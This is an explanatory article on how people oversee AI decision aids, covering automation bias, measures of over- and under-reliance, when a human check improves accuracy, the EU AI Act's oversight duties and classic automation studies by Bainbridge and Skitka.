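# Human reliance on AI output: automation bias, correct interpretation and effective oversight

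## What it means to rely on AI output well or badly

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it and can reject it. The system might flag a patient as seriously ill, score a loan application or match a face to a photograph. Researchers and policymakers often recommend such oversight for lending, hiring and medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. It works only if overseers accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, and people disagree about whether they can. Some argue that overseers who know a system's limits can catch its errors, others that people in general cannot, and others that people lose more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

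### One alert and four possible outcomes

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had to make such a check a few years ago. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged a newly arrived elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Her blood pressure was dangerously low. Hospital protocol called for intravenous fluids after a sepsis flag, in a large dose according to Euronews (2025), and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, so the fluid could end up in her lungs. When he said so, the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure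 without adding fluid.

The charge nurse accepted the same output that Hart rejected. The woman may well have had sepsis, though the published account doesn't settle this, but the treatment that protocol attached to the flag did not suit her. Whether Hart caught an AI error therefore depends on whether one judges the flag or the advice that came with it. Judged as advice to give fluids at once, the output was wrong, and he was right to reject it.

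Any check of this kind can end in four ways, depending on whether the output is right and whether the overseer accepts it.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Right decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| Output is wrong | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Right decision |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, as Hart would have done if he had hung the fluids. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. If the woman's kidneys had been sound, Hart's refusal would have delayed a treatment she needed. Under-reliance also includes not using a helpful system at all, which can't be measured by counting accepted and rejected outputs. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Older research on automation calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and uses "abuse" for managers imposing automation without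 regard to the people it affects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces these terms to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997.

Some papers define these terms over a whole set of decisions rather than one decision at a time. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) generally uses "over-reliance" to mean that a person accepts a larger share of outputs than the system gets right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists that test beside two others: whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, and whether wrong suggestions lead people to abandon correct answers more often than right suggestions lead them to abandon mistaken ones. An example from Schoeffer's team shows that the same acceptance rate can produce very different results. Suppose a system gets seven of ten decisions right, and an overseer accepts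 seven of its outputs. If those are the seven right ones, all ten final decisions are right. If they are the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four final decisions are right. In both cases the acceptance rate is 70%, which matches the system's accuracy. The definitions in the table are therefore safer because they apply to each output separately, but they require a known right answer (the ground truth) for every case.

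### Reliance is behaviour and trust is an attitude

Reliance is different from trust, though people often use the words interchangeably. Reliance is what an overseer does with an output, while trust is what the overseer feels or believes about the system, and it builds up over time. Trust can encourage reliance, but a hurried clerk may accept outputs from a system they dislike, and a confident specialist may overrule a system they think highly of. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

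People may rely heavily on an aid even when they underestimate its accuracy, as an early experiment shows. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka had students run a simulated flight with a computer aid that prompted them to act. She told them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time. The students later estimated about 82% on average, so if anything they trusted the aid too little. Yet when six of its directives contradicted the instruments, the students followed about four on average, and only one student followed none. On a trust questionnaire, these students would have appeared mildly sceptical, so such questionnaires are poor evidence of how well people oversee a system.

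### Automation bias, complacency and the errors they lead to

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person acts on an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Students in her study made this error when they followed the aid even though their gauges contradicted it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events on which it stayed silent, while students without an aid missed 0.2.

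Omission errors fit the table of four outcomes if silence counts as an output. When a monitoring system raises no alarm, its output is in effect that nothing is wrong, and a nurse who therefore does not look at the patient has accepted that output. If an organisation shows overseers only the alerts, they can correct false alarms but have no occasion to catch problems the system missed.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A complacent overseer misses contrary evidence by not looking for it, while one with automation bias may see the evidence and still follow the machine. The two overlap in practice, but researchers studied them separately for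 a long time before that review tried to explain them together. The EU's AI Act uses "automation bias" to mean a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on an output.

Automation bias is only one possible cause of over-reliance. An overseer can gather the evidence, weigh it honestly and still accept a wrong output because the case is hard or they lack the knowledge to see the mistake. Telling that person to defer less will not help. Under-reliance also has several causes, including overconfidence in one's own skill and algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human judgement that persists even after people see the algorithm do better.

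### Two things called bias

A warning to an overseer about "bias" may refer to the overseer's own tendency to defer to the system or to a skew in the system's outputs. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, found the second kind in medicine. He told Scientific American that some algorithms in patient care turned out to be racist, and that such algorithms screen 100 to 150 million people a year. Fixing either kind of bias leaves the other in place, so warning nurses about automation bias does not correct a racist algorithm.

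*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as detecting unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An unfair output disadvantages people because of a trait such as sex or ethnic origin, and it can be much harder to spot than a plain mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses an example from Langer's team. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and a system picks four of the men and three of the women for interview. The selection rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. If the company that built the system has set a minimum above 75%, the overseer has numerical evidence of unfairness. But each decision may look reasonable by itself, so an overseer who reviews candidates one at a time has little chance of noticing the disparity. In groups this small, the gap is only one person, so the overseer still has to judge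 whether it is meaningful.

The two kinds of bias can also combine. An overseer who defers to the system passes its bias on to the people affected, while one who doesn't defer still brings other mental habits to the decision, such as neglecting base rates (overlooking how common something is to begin with). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines what happens when people with this habit use a model skewed by imbalanced training data.

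### How researchers measure reliance

The crudest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's output. Agreement is weak evidence of reliance, because a doctor who would have called a scan clear anyway has not relied on a system that also calls it clear. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues applied a range of measures to more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners. People and AI agreed in as many as 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely between settings.

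Two rates follow from the table of outcomes. The over-reliance rate, o, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. The under-reliance rate, u, is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of zero.

Other measures track whether the output changed anyone's mind. For these the overseer has to record an answer before seeing the AI's, a procedure known as independent judgement first. The switch fraction counts the cases in which the two answers differed at first and gives the share in which the person moved to the AI's answer. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

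weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |AI's answer − first answer|

If someone values a house at 200,000, sees an AI estimate of 300,000 and settles on 275,000, their weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person kept their original estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good, so a high score may reflect good sense or gullibility.

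Two newer measures fix this problem. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate, but only eight reported an under-reliance rate.

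The same review gives some reason to treat all these numbers with caution, because 20 of its 22 experiments had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 used novices. Many workplaces do neither. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that real overseers often see the AI's recommendation from the start, and that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. The measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that chatbot answers can be partly right or can concern matters with no agreed right answer. In those cases, it is unclear what would count as "accepting a wrong output".

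One more tool separates skill from willingness. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can split an overseer's record into error detection (telling wrong outputs from right ones) and a general readiness to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice in this way. Let H be the share of right outputs the overseer accepts, which is 1 − u, and let F be the share of wrong outputs the overseer accepts, which is o. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

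d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. d′ ("d-prime") measures error detection and is zero for an overseer who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. The criterion, c, measures reluctance to accept outputs and is negative for someone who accepts most of them. If an overseer rejects more wrong outputs after a stern warning, but also more right ones, the over-reliance rate has fallen even though d′ may not have changed.

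Accuracy figures can miss changes in how people make judgments. In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme linked some of the words in a puzzle. AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they needed before saying yes, but did not significantly change their overall accuracy.

Detecting an error does not correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which it treats as signal detection, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and the means to stop or change what the system does. Hart noticed the problem himself, but the treatment changed because a physician happened to be within earshot.

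### When a check makes decisions more accurate

The two rates make it possible to work out what a check is worth. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share p of them. The overseer accepts a share 1 − u of those right outputs, which yields p(1 − u) right decisions. The system is wrong in a share 1 − p of cases, and the overseer rejects a share 1 − o of those. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one produces the right one, which yields another (1 − p)(1 − o). Adding the two gives

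accuracy after the check = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

This is the formula of Schoeffer and colleagues, correct acceptances plus correct rejections, in terms of the two reliance rates.

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), and an overseer rejects 10% of its right outputs (u = 0.1) and accepts 70% of its wrong ones (o = 0.7). In a hundred cases, the overseer keeps 72 of the 80 right outputs and catches 6 of the 20 wrong ones. That makes 78% of decisions right, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Anyone who looked only at the six caught errors would call the check a success. Such losses also occur in real experiments, and they can be larger. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people helped by a lie-detection model that was about 90% accurate reached only 76% accuracy.

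A check improves on the AI alone when its accuracy exceeds p. Subtracting p from both sides leaves the condition

(1 − p)(1 − o) > pu

The left side is the share of all cases in which the overseer catches an error, and the right side is the share in which the overseer rejects a correct output. As p rises, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to reject by mistake, so the overseer must reject a smaller share of correct outputs for the check to break even. The table gives the highest under-reliance rate at which a check still breaks even.

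| AI accuracy | Overseer catches 30% of errors | Overseer catches 60% | Overseer catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 15% | 25% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

If a system is right 99% of the time and an overseer catches 30% of its errors, the check starts to do harm once the overseer wrongly rejects more than about three in a thousand right outputs.

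Schoeffer and colleagues identify two further limits, both for systems that do better than chance. First, an overseer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all will on average never beat the AI. With a 70% accurate system, a person who accepts 70% of outputs at random ends up 58% accurate, and would do best to accept everything. Second, an overseer who rejects too many outputs will do worse than the AI alone, however skilled they are. A 90% accurate system makes ten errors in a hundred outputs, so an overseer who rejects more than twenty must reject more correct outputs than there are errors to catch.

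In signal detection terms, the overseer in the worked example has some ability to detect errors, with a d′ of about 0.76. The textbook assumption is that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, if this person could change only how readily they accept outputs, they would do best by accepting about 99% of right outputs and 93% of wrong ones. Their final accuracy would be about 80.4%, less than half a point above the AI alone. If they instead aimed for equal rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, accuracy would fall to about 65%. A high over-reliance rate can therefore be a sensible policy for someone with weak evidence and a fairly good system, rather than a sign of laziness. To do much better, they would have to get better at detecting errors.

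Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one often do different amounts of harm, although the analysis so far treats them as equally bad. If accepting a wrong output does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the check is worth having when k(1 − p)(1 − o) > pu. In the worked example, this holds when k is above 1.33, so a check that lowers accuracy can still reduce harm. A hospital might accept lower accuracy for this reason when a dangerous drug is involved. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which include the quality of decisions, preventing harm and promoting fairness.

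The formula also holds only for choices between two answers. When there are more, an overseer may replace one wrong diagnosis with another, so the formula gives the most that the check could achieve. The break-even table also assumes that an overseer's rates stay the same as the system improves, but they may change. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that at the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, reviewers caught false matches less than half as often as at looser settings. The errors that a stricter system still makes are the ones that fool people too, so o can rise along with p.

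## The view that informed overseers can catch the errors

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains an unusually detailed version of this view. The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, such as tools for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. The people who oversee these systems must be able to understand them, stay aware of their own tendency to defer to them, and overrule them. The European Commission, which proposed the law, estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, an analysis by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier.

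One argument for such a rule is that a person should answer for decisions that affect other people. Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act and EU data protection law share the aim that nobody should face an automated decision without the possibility of human intervention. Another argument is that some judgements depend on context. The Act does not specify, for example, how much unequal treatment by an AI system is too much, so someone who knows the case has to judge. The nurse Adam Hart had such knowledge when he saw the dialysis catheter that made the standard response to a sepsis alert dangerous. He could also act before the harm occurred, which fits the purpose of oversight in Article 14, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

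In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that people may place "such confidence in AI that they trust it more than their own judgement". It cited experiments, accepted that a human check is not feasible in every case, and called for safe design and properly trained overseers to overcome automation bias. The claim is therefore that people can catch errors if they have the right information, training and powers. An experiment in which untrained volunteers follow bad advice does not refute this, because a critic would have to show that people still fail when those conditions hold.

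### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 places its duties on the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, which requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The errors that reach overseers are therefore the ones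 that earlier checks missed.

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first, point (a), is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A loan officer might need to know that a scoring model is less reliable for self-employed people because its developers trained it mostly on salaried borrowers. Monitoring also covers more than single outputs, because some failures, such as a sudden jump in refusals, are visible only across many cases.

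Under point (b), which deals with automation bias, overseers must be able to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system's output automatically or too heavily, particularly when it supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. The word "remain" suggests that a warning on the first day is not enough, since complacency can set in later. Overseers need not assume that they are deferring in every case, but they have to keep the possibility in mind, perhaps by asking what they would have concluded without the output and which other evidence supports it. However, overseers who know that they tend to defer may still not know where the system goes wrong. Awareness alone might only make them more reluctant to accept any output, right or wrong.

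Point (c) bears more directly on error detection. Overseers must be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", for example by using available interpretation tools and methods. Even an accurate output can mislead someone who misreads it. A credit risk score of 80 out of 100 might mean an 80% chance of default, or it might mean that the applicant is riskier than 80% of other applicants, nearly all of whom will repay. The overseer needs to know which it means and what the developers trained the system to predict. If they trained a hiring model on managers' past ratings, a high score predicts a good rating, not necessarily good work. Explanations also need interpretation. Highlighting the parts of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis is right.

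Points (d) and (e) concern overseers' power to act rather than their knowledge. Under (d), overseers must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under (e), they must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure. For example, a recruiter could use the power in (d) to put a rejected candidate back on the shortlist, and the power in (e) to suspend the tool after noticing that it has rejected every applicant over fifty.

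Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same false match 9% of the time, but at least one will reject a true match 19% of the time. The second reviewer will catch few additional false matches if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers.

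EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may have especially serious consequences. Under Article 26, police still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a system's match from a search carried out after the event.

### Information, training and authority

Overseers need information to do any of this, and Article 13 requires the provider to supply it to the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with clear instructions for use. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and what might reduce it, known risks, the oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation, and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups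 of people. A deployer could use this information to estimate p, the system's accuracy, in the formula for what a check is worth. But Article 13 does not require figures for the overseers' own rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, so a hospital could know how often a system errs without knowing whether its nurses notice the errors.

Under Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence alone isn't enough, as Hart found when he needed a physician to change the treatment. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider has indicated. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk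 even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. A chart may identify the overseer, but it doesn't show that this person has the time or skill to find errors.

A weaker duty covers AI systems at every level of risk. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The lawmakers said a strict duty did not suit every organisation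 and burdened smaller firms in particular.

Organisations would still be unwise to ignore Article 4. In its guidance *AI literacy*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises them to keep records of their measures, because a lack of literacy can breach a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Before the amendment, the European Commission warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might not be enough in many cases.

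The amending law did not change Articles 13, 14 or 26, so the Act still requires competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems. But those articles do not apply yet, so for now the Act's main provision for preparing people to check AI output is the softened Article 4.

### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The amending law also postponed the duties for high-risk AI. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council also directed the Commission to specify where the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include human oversight, can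 be limited for some of these products because other EU law protects people equally well.

Delayed technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for designing human oversight.

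Whether these duties will cover a particular system depends on its classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May 2026, are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements. The draft, as quoted by Data Protection Report (2026), says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...", because it cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. A company therefore cannot take a tool that ranks job applicants out of the high-risk category by promising that a recruiter will review the ranking. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the draft as making human oversight a condition of compliance for high-risk systems.

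The draft does allow human involvement a smaller role in classification. A system with an Annex III use can avoid high-risk status if it meets an exception, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. How people use the system may help to show that it qualifies. The Commission would interpret these exceptions narrowly, and a provider that relies on one must document its reasons and register the system. Software that extracts information from CVs could qualify, while software that scores applicants' answers would not. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, but none appear to have been published by early December.

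### Laux and Ruschemeier's objections

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act assigns responsibility for automation bias to the wrong place, or at least to only one of the right places, and that authorities will struggle to enforce the duty. They do not argue that human oversight is futile.

Article 14(4)(b) binds providers because the Act is modelled on EU product safety law. Yet the known causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, training, the social environment and whether people have to account for their decisions. Deployers have more control than providers over most of these. A provider can improve the interface and the instructions, but it can't prevent a hospital from giving one nurse too many alerts to check. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They interpret the "necessary" training and support as including making overseers aware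 of automation bias, so far as the deployer controls its causes. They consider this interpretation plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

Awareness would also be hard to prove, although courts regularly establish other states of mind, such as criminal intent. If an overseer shows automation bias, that might be evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make them aware of it, but a single decision will rarely show bias. If a careful overseer accepts 30% of wrong outputs and a deferential one accepts 70%, the deferential overseer is only 2.3 times as likely to accept any particular wrong output, so one accepted error leaves plenty of doubt about which kind of overseer accepted it. The deferential overseer is about 69 times as likely to accept five wrong outputs out of five, but even this would demonstrate over-reliance without establishing that automation bias caused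 it.

Recreating the oversight process in an experiment would provide better evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive for most legal cases. They leave open whether psychologists will develop a useful standard test for automation bias, and note that researchers still dispute how well an existing test of unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour. For now, they think courts would have to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records. Time stamps might show, for instance, that an overseer approved every file within a few seconds.

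A court would also need to know which decision was right. In the hiring example, where a system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the provider might define fairness as a selection rate for women of at least 80% of the men's. That definition would not bind the overseer, who would have to consider EU discrimination law to protect applicants' rights. Courts applying that law have relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. If the provider, deployer and court disagree about what counts as unfair, it is hard to establish that an overseer wrongly accepted an unfair output.

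The Act also has no provision on under-reliance to match Article 14(4)(b). Automation bias is the only cognitive bias it names, and Laux and Ruschemeier found little in its drafting history to explain why. They worry that providers will protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to doubt the output. Overseers might then reject too many correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. The omission could reflect a deliberate choice to favor human autonomy and accept some human error. In the earlier formula, this could mean setting k, the relative harm of accepting a wrong output, above one. That seems reasonable for a face match that could lead to an arrest, but it is harder to defend in cancer screening, where rejecting a correct alert could lead to a death.

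### Does "effectively" require results?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a short notice that users may over-rely on the system would not be enough to satisfy Article 14(4)(b). They judge every measure taken under Article 14 by its effectiveness, because the article requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee. On this view, a provider that never finds out whether its notice made anyone more aware has not complied. If awareness does not reduce automation bias, providers and deployers would have to adopt proportionate measures that research shows do reduce it.

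Article 14 could be read more narrowly, because it requires only that people "can" oversee the system and "are enabled" to remain aware, which describes an opportunity rather than an outcome. A provider might argue that it supplied the opportunity and that the deployer's exhausted staff failed to use it. But the provider would still need some evidence that suitable people working in reasonable conditions can catch the system's errors, and a notice doesn't show that. Getting this evidence seems to require some kind of test.

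Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and suitably trained, and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but every item could be in place while the overseer still misses most errors. The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override them accurately. Researchers could also compare interfaces or working arrangements to see which produces the best oversight.

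Such experiments need specialist staff, and results from one workplace may not transfer to another. To estimate an over-reliance rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need to observe responses to about 96 wrong outputs, which takes about 1,900 ordinary cases if the system errs 5% of the time. Researchers could insert known errors to save time, but people might behave differently when errors are more common than in their normal work. Researchers must also include correct outputs to measure under-reliance.

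Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. They warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including under-reliance and other relevant biases. They also mention a less costly option, a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. This would be more useful than asking whether the overseer has read a warning, but its value would depend on how well the remedies work, and the evidence on training and warnings is mixed.

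### When a human sign-off still counts as automated

A deployer that satisfies the AI Act may still have made an automated decision under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. A bank might try to avoid Article 22 altogether by having an employee sign each loan refusal.

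The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay, and lenders use the scores when deciding on loans. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier take the test to be whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated result, even if the employee had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

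Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concern how the provider designs a system and how the deployer organises oversight, while the SCHUFA test concerns the whole process that led to a decision. A trained loan officer who knows about automation bias and has full authority to approve an applicant may still refuse everyone with a low score. Under the SCHUFA test, those refusals could count as automated. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it is almost impossible to prove from the outside that a human really made a decision. A high rate of agreement with the score would not show whether officers had made their own decisions. A better test would be to show officers the same file with different scores and see whether their decisions change.

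### Automation bias in US guidance

Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also have rules on human involvement in AI-driven decisions, although Langer, Lazar and Baum describe them as less specific than the EU's. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mentioned automation bias in its September 2022 guidance on software that advises clinicians. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. In the guidance, which it revised in January 2026, the FDA warned that over-reliance is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, or when clinicians have little time. It treated software that raises alerts for life-threatening conditions, such as sepsis, as a medical device.

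The FDA used the risk of automation bias to help decide which software to regulate. Under the EU Act, this risk is not a criterion for high-risk status, and Laux and Ruschemeier regard this as a gap. A provider might judge that its tool falls under an exception because it only supports a human assessment. Article 14 would then not apply, even if the people using the tool follow its output almost every time. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check their safeguards against Article 14(4)(b) before claiming such an exception.

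## The view that people cannot be relied on to oversee AI

The AI Act assumes that people with the right training, information and authority can catch the errors a system still makes. Critics think people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, however well their employer has prepared them, and that telling them to stay alert changes little. They argue that nobody should count on overseers as the main protection, even if overseers catch some errors.

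### Bainbridge's ironies

This argument is older than modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She described engineers who automate as much of a process as they can because they consider human operators unreliable. This leaves those same operators to monitor the machine and do the hardest tasks, which nobody worked out how to automate.

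Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator will not watch closely for that if the alarm has worked for years. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge commented that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

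Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The computer may weigh more factors, more quickly, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear how the operator should know which results to accept.

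Neither point fully applies to overseeing AI. The half-hour limit applies to people waiting for a signal on a quiet screen, whereas a loan officer who opens one file after another has something to do each time. The second argument doesn't account for an overseer who is a worse judge than the system overall but knows something it doesn't, as the nurse Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. That argument is strongest where the overseer has only the information that the system has, or where the system acts too quickly for anyone to follow, as many AI agents do.

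### What the flight simulations measured

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested how well people monitor an automated aid. In one NASA experiment, Skitka had 80 students fly eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The gauges and map were on the same screen, so checking the aid took only a glance. Even so, students followed the aid although they did not fully trust it, and 23% of those who had it followed all six wrong directives.

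The aid still improved students' overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right (83.0 correct responses against 71.9) and much worse on the other 12 (about 5.6 against 11.8).

The results do show that the human check added little. Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right, and the students improved on that by less than one event in a hundred. They corrected between five and six of the aid's errors but failed to respond properly to about five events that it had handled correctly.

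Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Neither a second crew member, nor an instruction to verify every directive, nor the word "Verify" beside each directive on the screen made a significant difference. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 wrong directives, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training, but missed just as many of the events that the aid did not flag. Skitka did not report whether they also ignored more of the correct directives, so part of the improvement may have come from a general reluctance to follow the aid.

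The result for pairs gives reason to doubt that the AI Act's rule requiring two people to confirm a face match will work well. However, the Act requires the two people to check separately, whereas Skitka's pairs worked together and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve.

Airline pilots made errors similar to those of students earning course credit, who may take less care than professionals. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which researchers reminded pilots of five other signs that would accompany a real engine fire. When the automated system then gave a false fire warning, almost all the pilots shut down the engine.

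In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether pilots would perform better if researchers held them accountable. Holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that was never there, so an overseer's sincere statement that they checked an output is weak evidence that they did.

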